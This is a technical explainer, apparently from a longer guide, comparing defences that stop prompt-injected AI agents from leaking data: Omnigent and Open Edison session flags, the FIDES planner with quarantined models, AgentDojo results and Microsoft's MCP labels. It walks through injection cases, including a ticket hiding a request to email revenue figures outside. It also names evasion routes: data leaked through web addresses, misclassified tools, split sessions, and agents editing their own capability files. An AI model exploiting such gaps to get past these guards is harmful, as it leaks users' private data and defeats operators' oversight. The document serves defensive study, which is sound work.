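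Operators need to be able to edit the capability files, but others may be able to edit them too. By default, Bernstein doesn't include the files' folder among the paths that any agent role may modify. However, the *Enterprise evaluation guide* warns that the separate working copies Bernstein gives to agents are not a security boundary. Unless the operator adds a sandbox, an agent can run any code with the privileges of the system it runs on, so an agent with shell access could rewrite the tags for later runs. A project downloaded from a stranger might also include its own capability file, which would take precedence over the defaults. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping agents in a sandbox without write access to these files, and by checking the tags in force before each run with Bernstein's command for listing them.

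Bernstein can't work out a tool's tags from the tool's code, and the tags don't cover network traffic outside the declared tools. Bernstein's guidance is to use a sandbox and separate network restrictions for that traffic. Because of these limits, the guidance for security teams describes the check as reducing their exposure to prompt injection, not eliminating it.

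## Omnigent and Open Edison, which block the outgoing step of a session

Bernstein rejects many harmless runs because it evaluates them before the agent has read anything. Omnigent and Open Edison, two open-source programs, instead let an agent start a run, which their makers call a session, with tools for all three conditions. They record what kinds of data the agent reads and block an outgoing call once it has read both private data and untrusted content.

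### How Omnigent's flags work

Omnigent comes from the data company Databricks and is still in alpha. It wraps existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and intercepts their tool calls. Operators control the agents through contextual policies. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* (Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues) describes such a policy as a function that takes the session's saved state and a new event, such as a tool call. The function returns an updated state and a decision to allow the call, deny it, alter it or ask the user. Omnigent's server keeps the state between calls.

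A policy against the lethal trifecta needs very little state. Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, in *Innocent until combined*, use one flag for private data and one for untrusted content. Each turns on when the agent reads that kind of data and stays on for the rest of the session. In pseudocode:

```
private = off
untrusted = off

for each tool call:
    if the call sends data out, and private and untrusted are both on:
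        deny the call
    else:
        run the call
        if it returned private data:        private = on
        if it returned untrusted content:   untrusted = on
```

The agent may read in any order, and the policy does nothing until a call would send data out.

A lookup that finds no matching document leaves the private flag off. This avoids some needless blocks, but a failed lookup can still be informative. For example, an outsider might find it useful to learn that a company has no file on a rumoured takeover. This is a small case of the implicit flow Denning described.

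### Three support tickets

Databricks demonstrates the policy on a support agent with three tools, which read internal documents (private), read customers' tickets (untrusted) and send email (outgoing). In the attack, a ticket contained an instruction that looked like a routine account note and told the agent to look up quarterly revenue in an internal document and send a copy to an outside mailbox. Without the policy, the agent did this and also sent the customer a status update. With the policy, reading the ticket set the untrusted flag, reading the document set the private flag, and Omnigent denied the email.

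The second ticket is from a customer who needs a new password-reset link. The agent reads the ticket and replies without opening an internal document. The private flag stays off, so the email goes out. Sinha and colleagues cite this as evidence that the policy has no false positives, meaning it never blocks harmless work.

But the password reset tests only the case where the agent needs no private data. Suppose another customer asks whether their plan includes weekend support, and the answer is in an internal document. The agent reads the ticket and the document, then writes a reply. Both flags are now on, so Omnigent denies the reply, even though nobody has attacked the agent and the customer is entitled to the answer.

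| Ticket | Private flag | Untrusted flag | Email | Harmful if sent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for revenue figures | On | On | Denied | Yes |
| Password reset | Off | On | Sent | No |
| Question about weekend support | On | On | Denied | No |

The flags are the same for the revenue attack and the weekend question, so a policy that uses only these flags can't treat them differently. The flags don't record the email's recipient or whether the email contains anything from the private document. Omnigent would deny both a reply that quoted the whole document and one that only thanked the customer for waiting.

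Legitimate tickets of this kind are probably common. Databricks describes the agent's job as reading a ticket, looking up whatever it needs and replying, which is the sequence the policy blocks whenever the lookup involves a private document. The flags also carry over to later tickets in the same session. If the agent handled the password reset after the weekend question, Omnigent would deny that reply too. An attacker could file a ticket that makes the agent open a private document, and so stop it from answering anyone.

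*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, reaches a similar conclusion about giving one label to everything an agent remembers from a session. It calls the method sound because it misses no leaks, but unusable because a single untrusted web excerpt restricts the whole session's memory. It instead labels each remembered item separately, and accepts that a label may be too permissive if the software misjudges the item's origin.

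### Open Edison and its levels

Open Edison is a gateway that passes an agent's calls on to MCP tool servers. One of its makers, 76SlashDolphin (2025), introduced it in *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News in September 2025. When a session is about to meet all three conditions, the gateway blocks the last step and tells the model to show a warning. The user can then review the situation in a web dashboard.

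Edison.watch's launch post, *OpenEdison*, describes the blocked step as a call to an external communication tool, as in Omnigent. The forum description is broader, because the step that meets the last of the three conditions could also be a read. For example, an agent might send an email, open a private file and then try to open a web page. Opening the page would meet the last condition, but the email went out before the agent had read anything private, so blocking the next email would be enough.

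Open Edison also has a rule about confidentiality alone. Each tool has a level, PUBLIC, PRIVATE or SECRET, and the gateway records the highest level the session has reached. If ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the levels of the tools called so far, then

session level = max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)

and the agent may write with a tool only if the tool's level is at least as high as the session's. This is Denning's combining operator applied to three levels in a line. After reading a PRIVATE file, an agent can still write to another PRIVATE file but not to a PUBLIC page. After a SECRET read it can't write to the PRIVATE file either.

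The level rule applies even when a session has no untrusted content, so it also stops an agent from publishing private data by mistake, which the trifecta rule allows. However, it blocks even more work that is harmless. A mail tool has the same level whoever receives the message. If the operator makes it PUBLIC, the agent can't email private data even to a colleague who is entitled to it. If the operator makes it PRIVATE, the level rule no longer stops the agent from emailing private data to a stranger.

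*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives an example of how early such a rule can take effect. An agent reads a restricted legal memo on its first call, and the system blocks every outbound call from then on. That agent is trying to steal data, but an honest agent that opened the memo would face the same restriction.

Operators should check how they have configured the level rule, because the launch post says the gateway blocks these writes automatically, while Edison.watch's README says only that it can block them, depending on the configuration. Edison.watch concedes that its simple method can be restrictive and requires too much human intervention, and it hopes to develop more precise rules that don't need a person.

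### Web requests that count only as reading

Both programs depend on operators classifying each tool correctly. Web requests are easy to misclassify because they bring in text and also send out an address, which can contain private data. Willison (2026) makes this point about Claude's web tool, which can bring in hostile instructions and leak data through the addresses it visits.

Sinha and colleagues say an operator might class a web request by its argument, as untrusted if the address is outside the company and harmless if it is inside. They don't say that an outside request should also count as outgoing. If the support agent had a web tool classed only as reading, instructions in the revenue ticket could lead the agent to put the figures in a web address and open it. Omnigent would allow the call even with both flags on, because the policy counts it as a read.

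A proposal for NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, had this gap. In *feat(security): add behavioral session tracker with trifecta detection*, gemini2026 (2026) classed web downloads only as untrusted input, and uploads and messages as outgoing. By contrast, one of the agents dmatrix built for Omnigent (*Omnigent Examples*) can't search the web after reading private code.

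Ayush Paul's attack showed that forbidding the agent to write its own addresses is not enough. Anthropic also had to stop Claude's web tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

An operator can class web requests as both reading and sending. Under the pseudocode above, an agent that has read a private file can still open one web page, because the untrusted flag is off when it chooses the address. Opening the page turns the flag on, and Omnigent denies the next web request. Allowing the first request is safe because no outside text influenced the address, but research that draws on private files would be limited to a single page.

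Leaks also occur when a guard omits a class of data source. *MCPHunt* (2026) used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to test a guard that tracked planted marker values and blocked writes containing them. The guard stopped leaks on eight of nine kinds of route. On the ninth, from the browser to local files, 46.2% of cases still leaked, and the guard had not registered responses to web requests as a source.

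### Who assigns the classes

In both programs, a person assigns the classes in a configuration file. If the agent could change them during a session, an injected instruction could get it to reclassify the revenue document as public and then email the figures without triggering the policy.

Omnigent gives the agent no tool for editing or removing a policy. The agent can propose a new one, but a person has to approve it. *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, by Sinha and Zaharia, states that a new policy also can't override an existing one, because a denial by any policy is final. These protections cover only Omnigent's own tools, so the operator still has to keep the configuration file out of reach of an agent with shell access, as with Bernstein's capability files.

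People can also assign the wrong classes. In Databricks' example, tickets count only as untrusted, although a customer's ticket may contain private details. An attacker could submit a ticket with instructions for the agent to read other customers' tickets and email their contents to the attacker. The agent wouldn't need to open an internal document, so the private flag would stay off and Omnigent would allow the email.

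Open Edison rejects any tool that has no entry in its configuration, so a tool that the operator forgets to configure can't run. It also accepts patterns that classify every tool on a server at once, which saves work but makes the classifications less exact. Its sample configuration marks saving a file with the same write field that an operator would set for sending a message. If Open Edison counts every such write as external communication, an agent that has read a web page and a private file can't save its notes on the user's own disk.

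### Making the rule more exact

The simplest improvement is to classify a call by its arguments as well as its tool, for example by counting an email as outgoing only if it goes to an address outside the company.

A tool for reading repositories may likewise open both public and private ones, so a single class for the whole tool will sometimes be wrong. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, suggests two remedies for SAMOS, a research gateway that tracks each session's confidentiality level. The tool can return a label with each result, or the developer can split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. With separate tools, the gateway can determine the class before the call, but the tool for public files must itself refuse to open private ones.

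Omnigent's policy for Google Drive uses arguments in this way. An operator marks documents as confidential, and once the agent opens one, it may write only to marked documents. The agent can keep working with the confidential material but can't copy any of it into an unmarked document, even one it recently created.

An exception for the weekend question would need to cover both the documents and the recipient. A policy's saved state can include the documents the agent has read, so an operator could write:

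```
if the call sends data out, and private and untrusted are both on:
    if every private document read so far is on the customer-safe list
       and the only recipient is the customer who opened the ticket:
        run the call
    else:
        deny the call
```

The reply about weekend support would go out, but Omnigent would still deny the revenue email because that document isn't on the list. The operator has declassified the listed internal documents by deciding in advance that customers may receive them, but the policy still checks every email.

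The operator has to put this exception inside the existing policy, because any denial is final and a second policy that allows the email would not override it. The exception may be unavailable in Databricks' hosted version of Omnigent, which supports only built-in policies. The built-in policies that Zaharia and colleagues list cover Google Drive, risk scores, costs and the purpose of a session.

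The risk score is imprecise. In Sinha and Zaharia's demonstration, each document the agent reads adds 30 points, and Omnigent denies outgoing email above 50. An attacker had altered a checklist so that the agent would send vendors' confidential prices to an outsider. The agent read two documents, which brought the score to 60, so it could not email the prices. With these settings, an email sent after the agent had read only one document would go out whether it contained the answer about weekend support or the revenue figures. Raising the threshold would reduce needless blocks but also let more data leave.

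A policy based on the session's purpose wouldn't separate the two emails either. In *Permission isn't purpose*, Sinha and Zaharia have a person approve a list of actions that fit the task. In their example, a database table contained planted instructions for an agent to give an outsider access to the table, and Omnigent blocked this because the task was only to check the data. But replying by email is part of a support agent's task, and they acknowledge that this kind of policy doesn't control what passes through an allowed action.

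Omnigent can also ask a person to approve the call instead of denying it. The person can read the email and check the recipient, information the flags don't include. But if every reply needs approval, people are likely to stop reading the replies. When a reviewer keeps approving the same kind of reply, the operator can add an exception for that document and type of recipient, and require approval only for unfamiliar cases.

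### Splitting work between sessions

The operator could also split the weekend question across two sessions. The first reads the ticket and chooses a topic from a fixed list, such as weekend support. Ordinary software passes the topic to the second session, which reads the internal document and replies to the address in the customer's account. The second session never reads the ticket, so its untrusted flag stays off and Omnigent allows the reply. An attacker could influence only the choice of topic. But the agents could answer only questions the operator had anticipated, and the operator would still have to make sure each reply was suitable for customers.

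If the first session could pass on free text, that text might include an injected instruction. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat instructions from one agent to another as untrusted. The receiving agent must also inherit the private flag. For example, the main agent might read the revenue document and ask a sub-agent to email the figures. If the sub-agent starts with only the untrusted flag on and reads no private documents itself, the policy will allow the email.

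*APPA* (2026), a research system that lets an agent split its work into branches, closes this gap by giving each new branch its parent's label. If the branch then reads something more sensitive, the stricter label applies to the branch and doesn't have to restrict the parent. APPA also keeps a permanent record of the branch's actions, so abandoning the branch doesn't erase them.

Inherited labels limit another use of separate sessions. Ntousakis proposes that an agent in a confidential session could start a second agent in a public session to look up public information. But the question sent to the second agent can itself contain confidential information. If the first agent asks for news about a company that its operator secretly plans to buy, the second agent's web search reveals the company's name. The public session is therefore safe only if something checks the question before it leaves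 the confidential session.

An agent can also get around the flags by reading a secret in one session and sending it in another. NVIDIA's reviewer gave this as one reason for rejecting the proposed tracker for NemoClaw. The reviewer also objected that the tracker could not determine what shell commands did, counted requests to internal services as untrusted, and only logged a warning. Omnigent and Open Edison block the call, but their flags also apply to a single session. If an agent can save a private file's contents where a later session can read them, the operator has to class that storage as private too.

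## FIDES, a planner that labels each piece of data

Omnigent and Open Edison restrict a whole session once the agent has read the wrong combination of data. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2025, instead labels every message, tool result and tool argument separately. It also keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so the agent can fetch a stranger's email and still send messages or change files afterwards. Microsoft has since included FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

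FIDES is a planner, the software around a language model that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The researchers built it in stages from a basic planner, and the stages show what each part contributes.

### How labels move through the loop

FIDES labels data for both integrity and confidentiality. Integrity has the usual two values, trusted and untrusted, while the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Two labels combine by the rule

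(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is trusted only if both i₁ and i₂ are. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Tools can give all the data they return one label or label each field separately. With separate labels, an email's date could be trusted while its body is untrusted. The user's request and the developer's instructions count as trusted and public unless the developer decides otherwise.

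The basic planner puts everything into the model's context and keeps one label for all of it:

```
context label = (trusted, public)

for each new message from the user or a tool:
    add the message to the context
    context label = context label ⊔ message label
    ask the model for its next action
    give the action and its arguments the context label
    if the action is a tool call:
        if the policy forbids it: refuse, and tell the model
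        else:
            run the call
            label the result with the combined labels of the call,
            its arguments and the data the tool read
```

Ordinary software assigns the labels, so the wording of an injected instruction can't get it a better label. But the basic planner still has label creep, because one email from a stranger makes every later call in the run untrusted.

### The two policies

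Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, give short names to the two main policies:

- **Trusted action:** a call may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context. The operator can also require some or all of the arguments to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the people allowed to read that data.

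Both are limits on labels. If a call f has the label ℓ and its arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the call passes when

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

where π_f and πᵢ are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts, and x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x. Trusted action sets π_f to trusted, with any readers. For a message sent to the recipients R, permitted flow sets the limit for the message text to R, with any integrity.

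Kolluri and colleagues apply trusted action to tools with serious consequences, such as those that make payments. A tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two policies. An agent that has read a stranger's email can still write to a colleague if the colleague may read everything that went into the message. In a trusted context, the agent can also send a document to someone who isn't permitted to read it, because the request must have come from the user. Researchers call this robust declassification, since an attacker's text can't trigger the release. A cautious operator can require both policies for every outgoing message.

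Permitted flow doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can gain. It can also distinguish the revenue email from the reply about weekend support, which Omnigent's flags treated alike. The revenue email would fail both policies, because the model had read the attacker's ticket and the outside mailbox wasn't allowed to receive the figures. The weekend reply would pass permitted flow if the operator had labelled the document it drew on as readable by customers. But if the model had also read an unrelated internal document earlier in the run, the basic planner would block the reply, because the context label would exclude customers.

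### Variables and the quarantined model

FIDES keeps the context label low by keeping data out of the context. It adapts the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which uses two language models. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

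If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1 without access to its contents. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

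The pattern also had a flaw, because hiding text from the privileged model doesn't make the text reliable. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it. Willison credits CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, with dealing with this flaw by turning the request into a short program and checking the data that enters and leaves each step.

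FIDES keeps a label on every variable. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label. If a field would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a new variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can read the other fields. This keeps the context label the same and preserves more useful information than hiding every result.

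The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a later call. FIDES replaces the name with the variable's contents before it checks the policy, so the argument has its own label, separate from the call's label. For example, an operator can require a trusted recipient but allow the message to come from a web search. In the example of Bob's document, this rule would block an address taken from untrusted notes.

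If passing a variable along isn't enough, the main model can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the model's context and makes the context label more restrictive. It can instead query a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable.

### A meeting request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. One email requests a meeting on Friday afternoon.

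With the basic planner, the model reads all three emails and the context becomes untrusted. The calendar call then fails the trusted-action policy, even if the emails are harmless. FIDES can complete the task as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables.
2. The main model has the quarantined model check whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
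3. The main model inspects the answer, which is yes.
4. It has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

If one of the emails also contained an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model can't send anything. The main model receives only the information that someone has requested a meeting. An Omnigent operator would need two sessions for a similar result, but FIDES needs only one run, and the main model can choose its questions during that run.

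### Why a yes-or-no answer carries less risk

A free-text answer could repeat the attacker's instruction, which the main model might then follow, but the word "yes" can't contain an instruction. FIDES enforces the format through constrained decoding, which lets a model produce only tokens that fit a given pattern. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no such limit.

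FIDES adds the format to the label, with the types in this order:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The answer about the meeting is still untrusted, because it came from untrusted emails. Once the main model inspects it, a strict trusted-action policy would block the calendar call. For the agent to complete the task, the operator has to accept untrusted yes-or-no values in the context. This is a fairly narrow endorsement, because the check still blocks the call if the model has read untrusted free text.

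The answer may also be false. *APPA* notes that even with its own fixed-format answers, an attacker can still choose the wrong value from the permitted ones. A hostile email could make the quarantined model report a meeting that nobody requested, or fill in the wrong participants. A false calendar entry is a nuisance, but a false yes that approved a payment could do serious damage.

The label records the type of the answers but not their number. Under the combining rule, two yes-or-no answers together still have the type yes or no, although they can carry two bits. Twenty such answers could distinguish about a million possibilities, so an operator who relies on this exception should also limit the number of questions.

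### Which tasks each planner can complete

The researchers classify tasks by whether the agent has to read data before it can choose its tool calls. In a data-independent task, the user's request determines the calls. Some of these tasks also need a model to process text, for instance to write a summary, but the text doesn't affect which tool the agent calls next. In a data-dependent task, such as the meeting request, the next call depends on what the agent finds.

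The table shows how three planners handle an example of each under the trusted-action policy. The variable-passing planner stores results in variables but has no quarantined model.

| Task | Basic planner | Variable-passing planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails as a Slack message | Blocked | Completed | Completed |
| Summarise three emails and send the summary on Slack | Blocked | Blocked if the model opens the emails to summarise them | Completed |
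| Add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one | Blocked | Unable to tell whether there is a request | Completed if the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer |

FIDES still cannot complete some data-dependent tasks. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file that other people can edit, the main model has to read the free text, and FIDES then blocks any action with serious consequences. Relaxing the policy for such files would also let through prompt injections in them.

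### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. It covers explicit flows, in which the agent's actions copy private data to a public place, but not implicit flows, such as a leak through the agent's choice of action. To state the property, let g be the effect of the steps in a run on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their private parts, written d₁ =_L d₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

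g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

If the agent follows the same path with different private data, the public data must come out the same. Because the definition only compares runs that follow the same path, it doesn't cover anything an observer could infer from which path the agent took.

For example, suppose the main model has read a salary file, and two public web pages are stored in variables. The model sends a contractor the first page if a certain salary is above $100,000 and the second page otherwise. Both pages are public, so the message passes the permitted-flow check, but a contractor who knows this rule learns something about the salary. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem for integrity, in which untrusted text can influence an agent through its intermediate decisions, sometimes only in a later session.

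A stronger property called non-interference would rule out both kinds of flow. The FIDES paper rejected it because enforcing it would essentially forbid any public write after a private read, as Open Edison's level rule does. Explicit secrecy is a compromise that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for phones, had already adopted.

An attacker can exploit an implicit flow only by influencing the agent's choice. This is possible when permitted flow is the only policy an outgoing message must satisfy, because the main model may then have read the attacker's text. Requiring a trusted context for every outgoing message would largely prevent this, but it would also block more messages needlessly.

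FIDES can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that software can check against the sequence of actions so far. For example, a rule could forbid deleting files after the agent has opened a message from outside the company. FIDES checks each call before running it, so it can refuse any call that would break the rule. It can't guarantee that the agent will finish its task or give a correct answer. If an email manipulates the quarantined model into writing a false summary, the user may still receive that summary, although it will be labeled untrusted.

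These guarantees depend on correct labels, and on a trustworthy user, main model and set of tools. By default, FIDES would have treated the prompt that an employee pasted into Claude Code in Anthropic's exercise as trusted, because it came from the user. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. The researchers assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, but acknowledged that people may have shared it more widely. The formal model doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets, which can also reveal information.

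The operator must also be able to control what the main model reads. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents whose inner loop can be inspected by other software and opaque agents, such as outside services that only exchange requests and responses. An operator can check an opaque agent's messages but can't substitute variables for the text its model reads.

### The AgentDojo tests

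The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. The security tests paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The injected text named the tools the agent should use, a technique that had been among the most effective attacks on GPT-4o. The researchers ran most tests with GPT-4o and some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and averaged the results over five runs.

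AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For instance, if one attack was in the body of an email, they labelled all email bodies as untrusted. The labels therefore covered every field where an attack could appear, but a real operator wouldn't have a complete list of those fields.

Unlike the full design, the tested version created variables only for untrusted data, not for private data, and didn't use constrained decoding, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tests therefore show little about how well the yes-or-no format works.

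The policies were also looser in that they required a trusted context for payments, deletions and similar calls but ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice, an attacker who had altered the invoice could have made the quarantined model return the wrong account number, and the policy would have allowed the payment. Willison's original pattern has the same flaw. FIDES can prevent this only if the operator requires trusted arguments, which would also block payment of legitimate invoices from untrusted sources.

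#### Attacks stopped

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o. The best defence previously reported on the benchmark, in which a model selects the tools a task needs and removes the others, reduced that number to 20. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because the main model could read an untrusted variable and continue as usual. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against any planner.

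AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three attacks against FIDES with checks as successful, all in Slack. The researchers inspected the discrepancies for every planner and found three causes. AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful although the policy had blocked the tool call. In other cases the policy permitted the action, such as creating a calendar event without participants. Some attacks changed only the wording of an answer, for example by making the agent praise a particular place. The count of zero therefore means no attack broke the policies, but a user could still have received a manipulated answer.

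#### Tasks completed

This table gives the share of user tasks that o1 completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

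With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the basic planner's on average across the four environments. With GPT-4o, the lead was only 8 points. The basic planner did better in travel, where many tasks used tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context. Hiding the text had no benefit there, but FIDES still had to handle variables correctly.

With the checks off, which isolates the effect of the variables, FIDES with GPT-4o had a task completion rate 23.7 points lower than the basic planner's, mainly because the model confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model consistently. With o1, the gap was only 6.3 points. Turning the checks on reduced o1's average completion rate from about 78% to 61%, so most of its loss came from the policies. Banking and Slack were the hardest environments, since more than 40% of their tasks were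 data-dependent, compared with 5% in the workspace and 10% in travel. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES was meant to block.

GPT-4o completed some tasks by luck. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o never read the untrusted transaction descriptions, but it judged one transaction suspicious because of its size and changed the password. With only the variable-passing planner, GPT-4o sometimes guessed the right hotel without access to the reviews. That planner completed 43% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 2% with o1.

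### Later tests

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, so these scores say little about how many tasks a current agent would complete. Kolluri and colleagues repeated the comparison with several models, including GPT-5, using the same policies. The next table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each planner completed without a person approving any blocked call:

| Model | Basic planner with checks | FIDES |
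|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% |

FIDES kept an advantage of 11 to 15 points. But even with GPT-5, it left more than 40% of tasks unfinished unless a person stepped in. When people could approve any blocked call, FIDES completed 78.9% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 72.3% for the basic planner.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent exaggerate the drawbacks of information-flow control, because many real agents ask for approval before they do anything consequential. With GPT-5, an agent that needed approval for every such action completed only 35.1% of tasks without help. This is a fair objection to the 2025 comparison, although it matters less for operators who would otherwise let their agents run unsupervised. FIDES didn't reduce approvals for every model. With GPT-5,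 its successful runs needed about 41 approvals in total, compared with about 40 for those of the basic planner with checks. To reduce approvals, Kolluri and colleagues later built Prudentia, a planner that tells the model about the labels and policies.

The extra queries also cost money. The same researchers estimated that FIDES with GPT-4o cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic planner with checks, depending on the environment. They had not tried to optimise the cost.

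Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested the FIDES policies with AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, whose model read every tool result directly. Their monitor, FORGE, could only block tool calls. With FORGE, the agent completed 32.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 79.0% without protection, and the share of successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 1.5%. That 1.5% included some attempts that FORGE had blocked. In the others, about 1% of attacked runs, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The result supports the 2025 finding that the policies alone stop nearly all attacks but also most of the useful work, and that FIDES recovers part of that work by hiding untrusted text.

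Completion rates can also miss some of the harm. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) compared a modified version of FIDES with a competing defence and measured how often agents gave answers their data didn't support. It concludes that overly conservative trust restrictions can silently break harmless workflows. An operator testing FIDES should therefore count the calls it blocks and also check the answers from runs that appear to succeed.

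## Microsoft's labels in Copilot CLI and Agent Framework

The FIDES researchers could label AgentDojo's data by hand because they knew where every attack would appear. In a product, the software that fetches the data has to label it, and the labels have to reach the software that checks the agent's actions. In 2026 Microsoft described experimental support for this in Copilot CLI, GitHub's programming agent for the command line, and in Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents.

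### Sending labels with tool results

Agents often get data from tool servers that other companies run. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how such a server can send labels through MCP by putting them in a metadata field of the tool result. The client, the program running the agent loop, combines this label with the context label and attaches the updated context label to the next tool call. Before the call runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the tool's policy and decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

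Clients that don't recognise labels ignore them, so a server can start sending them without breaking anything. But the labels protect nothing until a client checks them. They are not part of the MCP standard yet, although Microsoft wants to propose them.

A label can apply to a whole call or to one part of it. Microsoft gives the example of a call that posts an announcement in a channel on Teams, its chat service:

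| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole call | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Message text | Trusted | Two users |

Parts without their own label, such as the channel's identifier, take the label of the whole call. The message's label could differ from the call's if the model chose the channel after reading a stranger's text but filled in the message from a variable it had not opened. Copilot CLI is simpler and attaches one context label to the whole call.

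GitHub's MCP server was one of the first to send labels, which an operator turns on with a line in the server configuration. According to Microsoft, the server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. In *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool*, the GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026) records a stricter rule for issues, which are untrusted even in private repositories because users write them. This rule is safer because an employee may paste a customer's email into a private issue.

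The same record shows how easily a developer can get a label wrong. A search may return issues from several repositories, and the first version of the code labeled the whole result public if any match came from a public repository, even if the result also included text from private ones. A reviewer noticed, and the server now limits the readers to people who can read every private repository in the results. A search with no matches is still labeled public, which leaves the same small leak as Omnigent's failed lookups.

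If the server can't find out whether a repository is private, it sends the result without a label. Because the labels were not yet used to block anything, gokhanarkan preferred this to failing the user's request. Once a client uses labels to block calls, it needs a rule for results that have none.

Most servers send no labels. For these, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the client and the server and adds them. To use it, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that works out the labels, and choose or write a policy. A quicker method uses the hints that MCP servers can already give about their tools. A tool that only reads and has no contact with the outside world can always run. A tool that reads from the outside world, such as a web search, can run only if all its arguments are public. This closes the gap left when an operator classes web requests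 only as reading. However, the client has to trust the server's description of its own tools.

### What Copilot CLI checks

A user turns on label checking in Copilot CLI with the FIDES_IFC setting. The agent can then work within public repositories, or within private ones, without interruption. If it has read both a stranger's issue and a private repository, the context label is (untrusted, private) and the agent can't post publicly on its own. This restriction would have stopped the 2025 GitHub leak. When a call breaks a policy, the user sees a dialog.

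When Microsoft described the checks, they covered only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. An agent connected to both GitHub and a chat service could therefore read a private file through a tool that sends labels and post it to the chat service through a tool that Copilot CLI didn't check. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub appears to have announced wider coverage or a change in the feature's experimental status since then.

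### Two emails with different readers

Microsoft's gateway can use sets of permitted readers as confidentiality labels, as FIDES does. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has written to ask about the sales, but isn't entitled to see them yet.

Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the label

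{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent can show the reply to Alex but can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

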